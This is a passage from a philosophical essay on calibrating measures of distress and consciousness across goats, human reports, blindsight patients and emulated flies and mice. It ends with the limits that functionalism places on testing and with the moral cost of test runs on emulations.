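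Two of the same researchers and a colleague later got less consistent results. In *Investigation of reward quality-related behaviour as a tool to assess emotions*, Baciadonna, Briefer and McElligott (2020) compared how goats behaved before positive, negative and neutral events. The goats kept their ears back for longer in the neutral condition than in the negative one, which complicates reading this posture as a sign of unpleasant feeling. The team found no differences in the sound of the calls. The goats were most active and had the highest heart rates when they expected something good. The situations differed from those in 2015, so the earlier signs may still be valid within some range, but researchers should test them in any new situation before relying on them there.

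Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, argues that researchers who want numbers too often neglect construct validity, which is whether an indicator reflects what they mean to assess. She proposes five tests of construct validity and says an indicator should be both responsive and selective, just as a good medical test is sensitive and specific. For example, how often a goat calls is responsive to frustration but not very selective, because goats also call when they expect food. Mason also distinguishes brief emotions such as fear from long-lasting moods such as malaise, and both from the stress that builds up over a whole project. A goat's tail position during five minutes in a pen, for instance, doesn't show how the goat has felt over the whole winter.

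Mason wants laboratories to apply the same standard to humane endpoints. If an emulation's keepers stopped a run whenever arousal passed some limit, they would interrupt excited mice and miss quiet, miserable ones. Good validation would make such rules more accurate, but she doesn't think it can ever solve the problem of other minds, because we can infer what an animal feels but not measure it.

The goat design would be a useful test because a bad emulation would probably fail it. If modellers reproduced a goat's general arousal well but left out whatever makes frustration unpleasant, the emulated goat would breathe fast and call often both when it expected food and when it watched another goat eat. Its tail and ears would also look much the same in the two situations, whereas a living goat's differed.

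### Perceptual discrimination and subjective report

People can describe their experiences, which gives consciousness researchers a kind of evidence that goats can't provide. In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, Michel describes a typical experiment. A square or a diamond flashes on a screen, and another image quickly covers it. The volunteer presses a button to say which shape it was, then another to say whether she saw it or guessed. She does this about two thousand times.

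Her first answer shows how well she can discriminate between the shapes, and her second is a report about her own experience. Researchers usually express discrimination as a number called d′ ("d-prime"). In the simplest case, where she has to say whether a shape appeared at all, it is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often she says yes when there was a shape, F is how often she says yes when there wasn't, and z converts each proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If she says yes to 84 per cent of the shapes and 16 per cent of the blanks, d′ is about 2. Someone who says yes to only 50 per cent of the shapes and 2.3 per cent of the blanks also has a d′ of about 2. He picks up as much information as she does but is more reluctant to say that he saw something. Counting how often people say "yes" therefore mixes what they see with how cautious they are.

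Sceptics such as the philosophers Elizabeth Irvine and Alvin Goldman doubt that anybody can find out when reports of experience are wrong. They argue that checking these reports would require another accurate measure of consciousness, and that there isn't one. Michel replies that the second measure needn't be accurate. The makers of thermoscopes calibrated their instruments against the sense of touch, which they knew to be unreliable, and still ended up with a more reliable measure of temperature.

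He thinks each of the two procedures has a little credibility of its own, because each rests on a principle that is usually true:

- The better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it.
- People can usually tell whether they are conscious of something.

Suppose a large picture of a squirrel appears on a blank screen for three seconds at a time, and you press a button when you see it. Your d′, a measure of how well you distinguish the picture from the blank screen, is clearly a better guide to whether you are conscious of the squirrel than how often you blink. If some method of collecting reports produced results unrelated to d′ even in this easy case, researchers would have good reason to distrust those reports.

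Reports can also be evidence against discrimination. People with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when made to guess what is there, they do much better than chance. By the second principle, they would probably be able to tell if they were seeing something, so discrimination is probably misleading in their case. So a method of collecting reports is better than d′ alone if it agrees with d′ in ordinary cases and is more believable in unusual ones. Michel says researchers can calibrate their methods this way but doesn't claim they have finished doing so.

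Researchers can also calibrate a procedure by modelling its errors. Physicists did this with atomic clocks by working out how far stray magnetic fields and collisions between atoms would shift the reading. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks introspection is too tangled to model this way, calling it "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti". Michel is more hopeful. People who are unsure whether they saw a faint shape tend to say that they didn't, and researchers have developed experiments and statistics that reduce the effect of this caution.

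The makers of an emulated person would have an advantage here, because they could rerun the same moment with one part of the reporting process altered and see how her answer changed. This would reveal a good deal about why she says she is in pain and might expose some false reports, but it would not show whether a report that passed the test was true.

Agreement between the two procedures can also be weak evidence that they measure what they are meant to. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel points out this problem in a four-grade scale that volunteers use to rate how clearly they see, from no experience through a brief glimpse and an almost clear image to a clear one. Ratings rise as volunteers tell stimuli apart more accurately, and many researchers take the ratings to measure how conscious someone is of a shape. But a person can be fully conscious of a blurred shape, and then a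 low rating describes the shape rather than her consciousness of it. Pain ratings could mislead in the same way, because a patient's seven out of ten may describe how strong the sensation is more than how much it bothers her. If so, close agreement between her ratings and the firing of her pain nerves would be weak evidence that either one tracks distress.

### The primacy and arbitrariness worries

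Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees that calibration is possible but thinks that Michel's argument leaves two worries unanswered.

The primacy worry is that our confidence in discrimination comes from introspection. We believe that people who can pick out a shape are usually conscious of it because we notice by introspection that this is true of ourselves. It is hard to see how a measure that we trust only because it matches introspection could show introspection to be wrong. The psychologists Morten Overgaard and Kristian Sandberg conclude that no such measure can be more precise than the reports it came from.

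The analogy with thermometers is less helpful here than it seems. In the three-bucket demonstration, the same water feels warm to one hand and cold to the other, which shows that touch is unreliable even without a thermometer. People with blindsight consistently deny seeing anything, so their reports contain no such contradiction. Researchers also can't assume that two people, or one person on two occasions, had the same experience, so a difference between reports needn't mean that one is false.

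The worry about arbitrariness remains even if a derived measure is allowed to overrule its source. If two equally trustworthy friends disagree about whether it is raining and you can't look outside, you have no good reason to believe one over the other. Researchers may be in the same position when discrimination and report conflict. Some conflicts are easy to settle. For example, nobody believes patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind from brain damage but describe scenes that aren't there and insist that they can see. In harder cases, Mckilliam expects researchers to favor whichever evidence suits the theory of consciousness they already hold.

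His solution is natural-kind reasoning, which means repeatedly using inference to the best explanation to find real regularities and then relying on them. Suppose you put one hand into two buckets in turn. The second feels much warmer, but a thermometer gives the same reading in both. The two sensations don't contradict each other, because the buckets could easily differ in temperature. But touch and thermometers nearly always agree, and the best explanation is that both respond to temperature. If you can find nothing wrong with the thermometer, the best explanation of this disagreement is that your sense of touch was wrong.

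For consciousness, researchers would start from reports, look for abilities and brain processes that regularly accompany them, and infer a common mechanism. They could then use signs of that mechanism to judge a disputed report. Mckilliam tries this out on mental imagery. Some people say that they never see anything in their mind's eye, a condition called aphantasia, and psychologists used to have little idea whether to believe them. Several physical differences now support them:

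- If each eye sees a different pattern, a person sees the two patterns alternately. Imagining one of them beforehand makes most people more likely to see it first, but has almost no such effect in people with aphantasia.
- Frightening stories make most people sweat slightly. People with aphantasia react much less to the stories, though they react normally to frightening pictures.
- Most people's pupils respond to the brightness of an object they imagine. In people with aphantasia they respond only to real ones.

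Not all the evidence fits. People who score very low on an imagery questionnaire still take longer to compare two shapes the further they have to rotate one in their heads, just as other people do. But if a man reported vivid images and showed none of the three effects, and the experimenters could find no fault in their tests, they would have reason to think he was mistaken about his own mind.

For single reports, this is a good reply to the primacy worry. A dictionary maker learns spelling from what people write and can still find spelling mistakes in it. The method is much weaker against an error that everybody makes, because that error would be part of the pattern the researchers started from.

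A denial of imagery is harder to overrule than a claim to have it. If a woman said she had no images but showed all three effects, she might be mistaken, or she might have unconscious imagery. Mckilliam suggests looking for other people like her. If unconscious imagery exists, there should be a third group whose brains differ from those of both ordinary imaginers and people with aphantasia. If a thorough search finds no such group, the better explanation is that she is mistaken.

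Researchers could study distress in the same way, by finding what regularly accompanies people's reports of pain and then looking for it in mice. Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, gives a similar example with fish. In people, reported awareness of a stimulus goes with the ability to override a response it has prompted and the ability to quickly notice that a learned pattern has stopped holding. If fish had both abilities and lost them under the same conditions as people, that would be evidence that fish are conscious.

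The search for a third group no longer helps with an emulation, because someone who thinks that an emulation doesn't feel pain doesn't expect it to process injuries differently from a living brain. Natural-kind reasoning can therefore show that an emulation lacks part of the pattern that accompanies pain in people, but it can't settle whether an emulation with the whole pattern feels pain.

### Blindsight as a test case

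Michel used blindsight as his example of a case where report should prevail. The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks the patients' vision is conscious but degraded, and that they deny seeing because of a conservative response bias, which makes them too cautious to say they see.

Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that d′ comes from, makes it possible to calculate how much caution could explain. Imagine a patient who says that she sees something on 5 per cent of the trials with a light and 1 per cent of those without. She sounds blind, but

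d′ = z(0.05) − z(0.01) = −1.64 + 2.33 = 0.69

Suppose a woman with weak sight has a d′ (a measure of sensitivity) of 0.68, and is so cautious that she denies seeing nearly every light. The experimenters then show her two intervals, one with a light and one without, and make her pick one, so her caution no longer matters. On the standard assumptions, she should choose correctly about 69 per cent of the time. A doctor who knew only about her denials and this score might call it unconscious vision, when weak sight and caution would account for all of it. They wouldn't account for a score of 90 per cent, which would take a d′ of about 1.8.

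Michel and Hakwan Lau replied to Phillips in 2021. They accept that caution can explain some studies and that some patients are dimly aware of some stimuli. But they argue that caution doesn't explain the main findings taken together, because patients' awareness is clearly worse than one would expect from their ability to discriminate. They also suggest that a cautious criterion may sometimes be part of how things look to people, rather than a matter of how they choose to answer.

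Natural-kind reasoning suggests testing what else patients can do with stimuli in their blind field. If they could use the stimuli for other things that normally require reported awareness, such as overriding a prompted response, Phillips's reading would become more plausible. If they could only discriminate the stimuli, Michel and Lau would have the better case. But the two sides would first have to agree on which abilities matter.

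The same disagreement could easily arise over an emulated patient who guarded an injured arm and learned to avoid whatever had hurt it, but said that she felt no pain. One observer would say that she was in pain and failed to acknowledge it, another that she had nociception without feeling. Experimenters could vary what she stood to gain or lose from each answer to estimate how cautious she was and whether caution explained her denials. If it didn't, they would still have to decide whether to trust her report or her behavior.

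### When iteration has two places to stop

The strongest objection to this approach is that "consciousness" may cover more than one phenomenon. Touch and thermometers converged because both responded to temperature. Mckilliam sees several real phenomena around consciousness, including the availability of information for thought and action, the monitoring of one's own mental states, and perceptual processing. These overlap, but each is associated with its own abilities. Researchers who start by trusting reports may therefore arrive at availability or self-monitoring, while those who start by trusting discrimination may arrive at perceptual processing. He credits Phillips with first raising this problem about starting points.

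He explains it with Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero, a comparison he takes from Chang. One guesses a value *x*, follows the slope of the curve at that point in a straight line down to zero, and uses the place where the line lands as the next guess:

new *x* = *x* − f(*x*) / f′(*x*)

where f(*x*) is the height of the curve and f′(*x*) its slope. If the curve crosses zero only once, reasonable first guesses generally lead to the same answer. But take

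f(*x*) = *x*² − 5*x* + 4

which crosses zero at 1 and again at 4. Two people who start at 2.4 and 2.6 get these results:

| Round | Starting from 2.4 | Starting from 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| 1 | −8.80 | 13.80 |
| 2 | −3.25 | 8.25 |
| 3 | −0.57 | 5.57 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 4.40 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 4.04 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

They start 0.2 apart and finish 3 apart. From the second round on, each gets steadily closer to a correct answer, so neither sees a sign of trouble in their own figures. Neither has made a mistake, and more rounds won't bring them together.

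Distress, too, is closely related to other states, such as nociception, arousal and the motivation to avoid harm. A laboratory that started from facial expression could refine its grimace scale and build an emulation with detailed pathways from injury to the face. Another could start from stress hormones, refine its assays, and build an emulation with an excellent hormonal system. In each laboratory, the emulation and the indicator would support each other better every year. Yet the first might end up with a good model of how injuries show, and the second with a good model of arousal. They would discover that they had found two different things only by exchanging tests, and even then they would not know whether either was distress.

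Mckilliam doesn't think the objection is fatal. He suspects that researchers agree more than they seem to about starting from reports, though he calls this speculative. Agreement should be easier to reach for human pain, since few people would prefer a brain scan to a patient's own account. But for an animal that can't report, people have to choose which of its other signs most resemble a report, and they may choose differently.

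Psychiatric diagnosis is equally untidy, and psychiatrists have tried to apply epistemic iteration to it. The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin classified psychoses largely by their long-term course, and Kendler admitted in 2009 that nobody could have known whether that was the right feature to choose. He hoped the choice wouldn't matter in the end as long as the first diagnoses were roughly right. He expected "wobbly iterations" as psychiatrists shifted weight between different kinds of evidence, but he thought small wobbles would only slow progress.

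Kendler later became more doubtful. Stegenga (2013), in *Review of Kendler & Parnas (eds.) Philosophical Issues in Psychiatry II*, reports that by 2012 he thought one could be optimistic about some diagnoses and pessimistic about others. The review also mentions the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner's criticism that Kendler used "iteration" to mean gradual progress towards a true description, which was not what Chang meant.

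Kendler (2014), in *Toward a limited realism for psychiatric nosology*, gave up the claim that present diagnoses correspond to divisions in nature, because too many earlier ones, such as neurasthenia and monomania, had seemed just as real before psychiatrists dropped them. He proposed instead that a diagnosis is more real the better it connects with what else psychiatrists know, including genetics, brain imaging, the course of the illness and its response to treatment. But these kinds of evidence may favour different ways of dividing up patients, and then, he wrote, psychiatrists "may have to decide which kind of coherence we value most". He had hoped for much more in 2009. If genetics leads to one set of diagnoses and response to treatment leads to another, further research may improve both without showing which to use.

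Kendler remained confident that psychiatric illness in general is real, but he was less sure of the categories used to classify it. He quoted a cynical colleague who in 1912 compared classification to pouring a liquid from one set of bottles into another. Distress may be similar. We can be more confident that mice suffer than that their pain, fear and misery are separate states with a reliable sign for each. The keepers of an emulated mouse may likewise find it easier to support the claim that something is wrong with it than to identify the problem.

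Researchers would also have to decide which kind of coherence they value. An indicator that predicts how a living mouse will behave after an injury might be best for testing painkillers, even if it tracks nociception rather than felt pain. If the purpose is to protect an emulation from suffering, the same indicator could be the wrong one even if it fit well with everything else they had measured.

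## Which assumptions the checks on an emulation share

A laboratory that wants to protect an emulated mouse from suffering can check the emulation in several ways. It needs to know which assumptions these checks share before it can judge how strong the evidence is when they agree.

### The available checks

Comparing the emulation's connections with the wiring map it was built from mostly tests whether the builders copied the map correctly. A second tracing of the same brain by another team would also reveal errors in the map.

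Researchers can also compare the emulation's neural activity and behaviour with recordings they held back while building it. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose a battery of such tests for emulated people. The neural tests cover how often cells fire, how closely the firing of different cells is related, and how the network responds to stimuli. The behavioural tests include mazes, memory tasks and questions about private memories. An emulation does well by matching the original person's scores, even low ones, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic. Linssen and Koene also suggest improving the tests by checking that those meant to measure the same thing agree, which is a form of epistemic iteration. They call even a comprehensive battery "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity.

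A more demanding check is to interfere with the emulation and see whether it responds as a living animal would. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, removed the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, from a model of a fly's brain and nerve cord. With three sources of odour behind a wall, the intact model found all three in each of 20 runs, while the damaged model found none, though it still walked and avoided walls. When the same number of neurons was removed at random, the model still found 2.55 sources on average, so the number of neurons lost doesn't explain the failure. Simulated drugs are harder to test, because a model can respond properly to morphine only if it includes the receptors that morphine acts on.

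Koene's organisation, Carboncopies, is also developing a check with a known answer. *The Brain Emulation Challenge* describes a planned contest in which researchers reconstruct artificial brains. Carboncopies builds a circuit that does something specific, embeds it in virtual tissue, and produces the microscope images and recordings that a real sample would yield. Contestants must build a working emulation from these data without seeing the underlying model. One practice circuit has seven neurons and fires when exactly one of its two inputs is active. Nobody knows the full answer for a real brain, but here the organisers know exactly what the original does, so they can test whether the reconstruction does the same and list its wiring errors.

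An emulated person could also report how she feels, though her report comes from the system whose accuracy is in doubt.

### What each check takes for granted

In the table, a check relies on an assumption if the check could give a misleading answer about distress when the assumption is false. The entries are judgements about how the checks work, not published results.

| Check | The level of detail suffices | Like behaviour means like inner state | The simulated body is adequate | The data played no part in fitting | Running the right process suffices for feeling |
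|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neural activity | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lesions and simulated drugs | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic brains | Yes | No | No | No, if the answer stays hidden | Yes |
| Report (humans only) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Some entries depend on how researchers run the check. They need an adequate virtual face and a reason to trust what it expresses if they judge a lesion by its effect on the face, but not if they judge it by its effect on neural firing. Neural activity gets "partly" in the body column because a living brain constantly receives signals from its body, and a poor virtual body would send the wrong ones.

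Synthetic brains are the closest thing to a gold standard, but only for testing the method of reconstruction. Carboncopies' *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* says that some of its assumptions about how neurons encode information are almost certainly wrong or incomplete, and that revisions to the contest are expected over successive rounds. If the designers left a slow chemical signal out of the synthetic tissue, a method that ignored such signals could get a perfect score and then fail on a mouse.

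The three middle columns contain both "yes" and "no", so a laboratory can combine checks that don't share those assumptions. The first and last columns contain only "yes", so all the checks share those two. Researchers can at least test the first assumption by changing how much detail the emulation includes.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The body is the easiest thing to vary. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the wiring of a male and a female fly in virtual bodies and replaced the muscles with other devices, such as geared motors. In living flies, pushing on a leg joint makes the leg push back. This reflex survived in all 20 versions of the male's body and 19 of 20 versions of the female's. Walking depended much more on the device. Neither nervous system could coordinate six legs, so a separate controller moved them, and the male fly walked at 14 millimetres per second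 with the simplest device but at only 5 with a realistic pair of muscles. Slow walking in these simulations would therefore be a poor sign of low mood, because the choice of device changed the speed.

The mouse's keepers could run one emulated brain with several models of the facial muscles. If the emulation grimaced with all of them, the choice of muscle model probably wouldn't explain the grimace. But the keepers would learn nothing about whether the emulation needs a gut, a heartbeat or hormones to feel ill, because only the muscle model changes between runs.

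It is harder to make sure that a result wasn't built in by fitting. Modellers often credit an animal's wiring with some ability because a model with the real wiring does better than one with shuffled wiring. But a wiring map doesn't specify how excitable the cells are, and modellers may adjust such values until the real wiring works. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested how this affects a model of how flies learn about odours. When the values were chosen because the real wiring worked with them, the real wiring beat a shuffled version by 0.09 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. It won by the same margin when each wiring had its own best values. When Liu allowed only values consistent with separate evidence about the cells, the shuffled version won by 0.09.

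The result depended mainly on which type of cell was active. Imaging of living flies implies that one type makes up about 44 per cent of the active cells in this part of the brain. Near that figure, the model with the real wiring learned adequately under only 1 of 120 combinations of values. Real flies learn well, so Liu concludes that the model is missing something. Fitting had concealed this by favouring unrealistic values that compensated for the omission. A laboratory can therefore violate two assumptions in the table at once, because adjusting a model until it behaves correctly can hide its lack of detail. Some of Liu's other comparisons gave the same result under every method, including one showing that a fly needs its real wiring to remember its heading.

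Researchers can test an emulation's level of detail by adding missing features one at a time. In Minnick's model, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape couldn't activate the neuron for the jump muscle. In living flies, part of that connection is electrical, but the wiring map records only chemical synapses. The signal got through once the team added a connection to stand in for the electrical part. They could recognise the omission because they knew that flies jump. If a missing feature changed only how a state felt, there would be no missing behaviour to reveal it.

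To test whether similar behaviour means a similar inner state, researchers have to find out what produces the behaviour. Minnick's intact fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a larger set of arenas, compared with 18 per cent for a fly with rewired connections. The wiring therefore mattered, but less than an observer might suppose, because the team had written the rule that turned the fly left or right. The nervous system supplied only a number for how attractive the odour was. When the team set this number by hand, flies without a mushroom body found the odours again. Muñoz Arias rebuilt a published system of this design and also found that a hand-written rule controlled the navigation.

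Tracing the causes of an emulated mouse's grimace in the same way would reveal whether software attached to the face had faked it, but it would not show that the mouse was in pain, even if the grimace had the right neural causes.

### Regnault's test for emulations

Regnault compared thermometers of one type but different construction without knowing the true temperature. A laboratory could similarly build several emulations of one mouse, using different simulators or neuron models, and check whether the distress indicator gives the same result in each. Apart from chance variation, the original mouse would have reacted to a given injury in one way. If the emulations differ by more than chance variation would explain, at least one of them reproduces the mouse's reaction inaccurately. Applying Regnault's method to distress is a proposal by analogy, and no experimental results support it yet.

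Changing only the simulator is the weakest form of triangulation. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran the 2024 fly brain model on two conventional simulators. They stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, averaged each neuron's firing rate over ten runs, and plotted the rates from one simulator against those from the other. The points lay along the line where both rates are equal. But the two programs were solving almost the same equations, like two thermometers built to the same design. Their agreement shows that the software computes the equations correctly, but it doesn't show that the equations describe a fly.

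Rerunning an emulation with shorter time steps can still expose mistakes. A simulator advances in small time steps, and Linssen and Koene warn that overly long steps can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. If an emulation's signs of distress disappeared with shorter steps, they were probably a fault of the software.

The wiring map can matter much more than the simulator. Muñoz Arias's program matched an established simulator's output spike for spike. In the original fly brain model, sugar made a feeding neuron fire 66.5 times per second, compared with a published figure of 67.0. With the same equations and a map of another fly, the response was about half as strong. The flies or the methods of counting their synapses may have differed, so this doesn't mean that either model is wrong. The emulations in a comparability test should therefore all represent the same animal.

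Using different neuron models makes the test more demanding. Suppose a laboratory builds three emulations of its mouse. One treats each neuron as a point, another includes the neuron's branches, and the third adds slow chemical signals. The laboratory fits all three to the same recordings with equal effort and then simulates five injuries in each. If the injuries rank differently by grimace in the emulation with slow signals, those signals probably affect the grimace, and experiments on living mice can show which ranking is right.

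If all three rankings agree, the grimace doesn't depend much on the features that differ between the models. It could still depend on something that all the models leave out. A feature that doesn't affect the face might also make a great difference to how the mouse feels. The laboratory should therefore also compare the models on an indicator that slow signals are likely to affect, such as whether the mouse is building a nest some hours later.

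### Exact copies given identical input

As McKilliam pointed out, human reports can differ without conflicting, because the experiences may have differed. A laboratory can avoid this problem with an emulation by saving its complete state, starting two copies from it, and giving both the same input and the same random numbers. Both copies then go through the same states until somebody treats them differently.

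If two copies of an emulation behave alike, that shows only that the computer is working properly. The copies become useful when researchers apply a different measure to each. Suppose an emulated patient has just had a simulated burn. The researchers ask one copy to rate her pain from 0 to 10, and she says 0. They let the other choose between a painkiller and talking to her family, and she chooses the painkiller. Worsening pain between the tests can't explain the conflict, because both tests began from the same state. A living patient would have to take one test after the other, and the first might affect the second.

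The rating and the choice would be two measures of the same state, like two thermometers in one bath. If they disagreed about whether that state was painful, at least one would be wrong, but the comparison wouldn't reveal which. If they agreed, they could still share a fault, since both copies came from the same emulation. For example, the modellers might have made her habitually exaggerate, so that she overstated her pain and also wanted painkillers she didn't need.

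The method also assumes that identical processes produce the same feelings. If feeling depends partly on hardware, two copies on different computers could compute the same numbers but feel different things. Running both on the same type of computer makes this less likely, but does not establish that either copy feels anything.

### Why the last assumption resists triangulation

Whether or not it felt pain, a perfect functional copy of the mouse would show the same neural firing as the original, grimace after an injury and stop grimacing after a painkiller. A perfect copy of a person would also say "It hurts" in either case, because it would include the processes that lead the person to say so. These tests examine only what the copy does, so each result is equally probable whether or not the copy feels anything. The likelihood ratio of each result is therefore 1, and more tests of this kind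 would add no evidence about whether the copy feels pain.

Computational functionalism is the view that running the right process is enough for a mind, regardless of what the process runs on. If C stands for this view and D for the claim that the emulation is in distress, then

P(D) = P(C) × P(D | C) + P(not C) × P(D | not C)

Suppose the laboratory gives C a probability of 0.6 and assumes, for simplicity, that the emulation feels nothing if C is false. Good test results might raise P(D | C) from 0.5 to 0.95, which would raise the overall probability of distress from 0.30 to 0.57. No further tests of the emulation's functions could raise the overall probability above 0.6, because a perfect copy would pass them equally well if C were false.

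This ceiling affects claims of distress more than claims of comfort. On the same simple assumption, doubts about functionalism would make distress less likely, because an emulation that feels nothing isn't in distress. But if C is false because the hardware also shapes feeling, the emulation might feel something quite different from its original, and a match with a contented mouse would be weak evidence that it is comfortable.

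The best-known argument for functionalism is a thought experiment in which a brain is replaced piece by piece. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes it in order to oppose it. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that works in exactly the same way. The change is tiny, so the patient's consciousness presumably stays the same. They repeat this until the whole brain is silicon. The conclusion is that the patient must still be conscious, because the brain's function never changed.

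The weak point is the assumption that each step leaves her consciousness unchanged. Many tiny losses could add up, and she wouldn't mention them because the chips preserve everything she would have said. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that it would be very strange for a clear-thinking person to be so wrong about her own fading experience. His reply makes functionalism plausible, but it doesn't rule out the fading.

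Even someone who accepts the argument can doubt that it applies to emulations. The surgeons replaced each neuron with a separate chip, whereas an ordinary computer calculates what the neurons would do and stores the results in memory. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a view on which this difference matters. According to this view, a machine need not be biological to be conscious, but its own physical dynamics must have the organisation on which consciousness depends, not just simulate it.

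Wang's team also ran the fly brain on Loihi 2, a type of chip on which many small processors send one another spikes. They spread the neurons across 1,440 of these processors. This is physically more like a brain than a conventional simulation, and someone who thinks physical organisation matters might think it more likely to feel. A match between the firing rates on the two kinds of machine could not show whether that view was right.

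Other critics think that consciousness requires a living body. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort theories of consciousness by whether the critical factor is behaviour, computation, a system's own causal structure, the whole organism, or the organism together with its environment. A good emulation would match its original in behaviour and computation. Whether it matched in causal structure would depend on the hardware, and people would dispute whether a simulated body counts as an organism. In the paper's illustration using today's language models, different assumptions about the theories and the evidence give probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8. Emulations resemble brains much more closely than language models do, but estimates for them would also depend on which assumptions were chosen.

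People who work on emulation generally accept that they are making an assumption here. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) says that the project fits broadly functionalist views and that philosophical assumptions strongly influence the criteria for success. Linssen and Koene treat the feasibility of emulation as an axiom and leave the debate about consciousness to others. That is reasonable in a paper about tests, but a laboratory reporting on a mouse emulation should state its assumption. It can say that the emulation is probably in distress if running the right process is enough for feeling, and it shouldn't drop that condition because the emulation has passed more tests.

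### A staged programme from worm to mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, and finding out which biological details are essential before attempting mammals. They think emulations of the smaller animals could arrive within a decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* adds that maps and recordings from several individuals would let researchers test methods of predicting neurons' function from their structure.

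The programme in the table builds on these ideas, but the stages and failure criteria are a proposal and not an established protocol.

| Stage | What researchers test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic brains | Whether their method recovers a hidden circuit's function | The rebuilt circuit fails on new inputs, or a version with shuffled connections does as well |
| Worm | Whether the emulation predicts how one particular worm responds when they silence a neuron | An average of other worms predicts the response just as well |
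| Fly | Whether it reproduces a lasting state, such as the effects of isolation | The effects appear only with cell properties that measurements rule out, or reverse with another reasonable neuron model |
| Parts of a mouse | Whether the nerves, brainstem and face respond as they do in living mice | The face responds normally even when the simulated nerves are silent |
| Whole mouse | Whether several indicators respond as predicted to a mild injury and to relief | Emulations built in different ways disagree about which condition is worse |

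Before each stage, researchers should decide how large an error they will accept. If the emulation fails, they should find the cause and repeat the stage with new data, so that they don't test the emulation on data they used to correct it.

The worm stage is unfinished. According to Carboncopies (2025), nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes an impressive worm simulation that includes only 136 of the animal's 302 neurons. The fly models have since passed some difficult tests, but these mostly covered reflexes and particular circuits. Minnick's team wrote down its criteria in advance for 15 pathways of known function, and the model fully met them for seven.

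Success with flies would show that the methods can work and which kinds of detail matter. It wouldn't validate the mouse grimace as a sign of distress, since flies have neither the face nor the cortex that produces it. The evidence may get weaker as the animals get larger. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that physical limits on recording will force researchers to extrapolate from part of a mouse's brain. Researchers would then have the least complete neural data for the animal whose distress is most likely to concern them.

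### The moral cost of each round

An emulation that feels pain could suffer in every round of testing, whereas Regnault could repeatedly heat his thermometers, and even calibrate them badly, without harming them. Sandberg presumes that an emulated mouse suffers when a real one would, and that presumption applies to the tests as well.

The number of runs could be very large. For the main comparison in the odour-learning model, Liu ran the real wiring with 200 combinations of values, ten times each. In every run the model learned 60 odours, each paired at random with reward or punishment, so the 2,000 runs included about 60,000 simulated punishments, not counting the shuffled versions. The model represents a small part of a fly's brain, and few people would worry about it. A similar search using an emulation of a whole mouse with a painful injury would be much harder to defend.

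A flawed emulation might also suffer more than its original. In Minnick's unadjusted model, a weak odour signal activated about two thirds of the cells that normally represent smells, and the activity continued after the signal stopped. In a living fly, only 5 to 10 per cent of those cells respond to an odour. A comparable fault in an emulated mouse's pain pathway could turn a brief injury into something like continuous pain, and nobody would see it if the connection to the face was faulty too.

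Laboratories can reduce this risk by doing as much work as possible on isolated pathways and by testing the whole emulation first with food, warmth or company. They can also save a complete record of each run, so that researchers could later try a newly proposed neural indicator on the record without injuring the emulation again. They would still need new runs to test a change in the emulation itself. They would also have to decide whether to discard old versions, and Koene lists the disposal of imperfect emulations among the field's ethical problems.

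Researchers who grow organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue, face a similar dilemma. McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, considers deliberately making conscious organoids to learn where consciousness begins, so that later researchers could stay below that point. He rejects this plan, partly because research on some brain disorders may need tissue that can suffer. He would continue medical research and accept the risk because he puts treating human disease first, and he admits that this could be called speciesist.

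His argument is weaker for tests meant mainly to validate an indicator, since these don't treat anybody. They would largely benefit later emulations, which a better indicator might protect. That benefit could justify some mild and carefully limited tests, but only if the results are likely to improve the indicator. It can't justify hurting an emulated mouse to find out whether emulations feel pain, because the mouse would respond the same way whether or not it felt pain.
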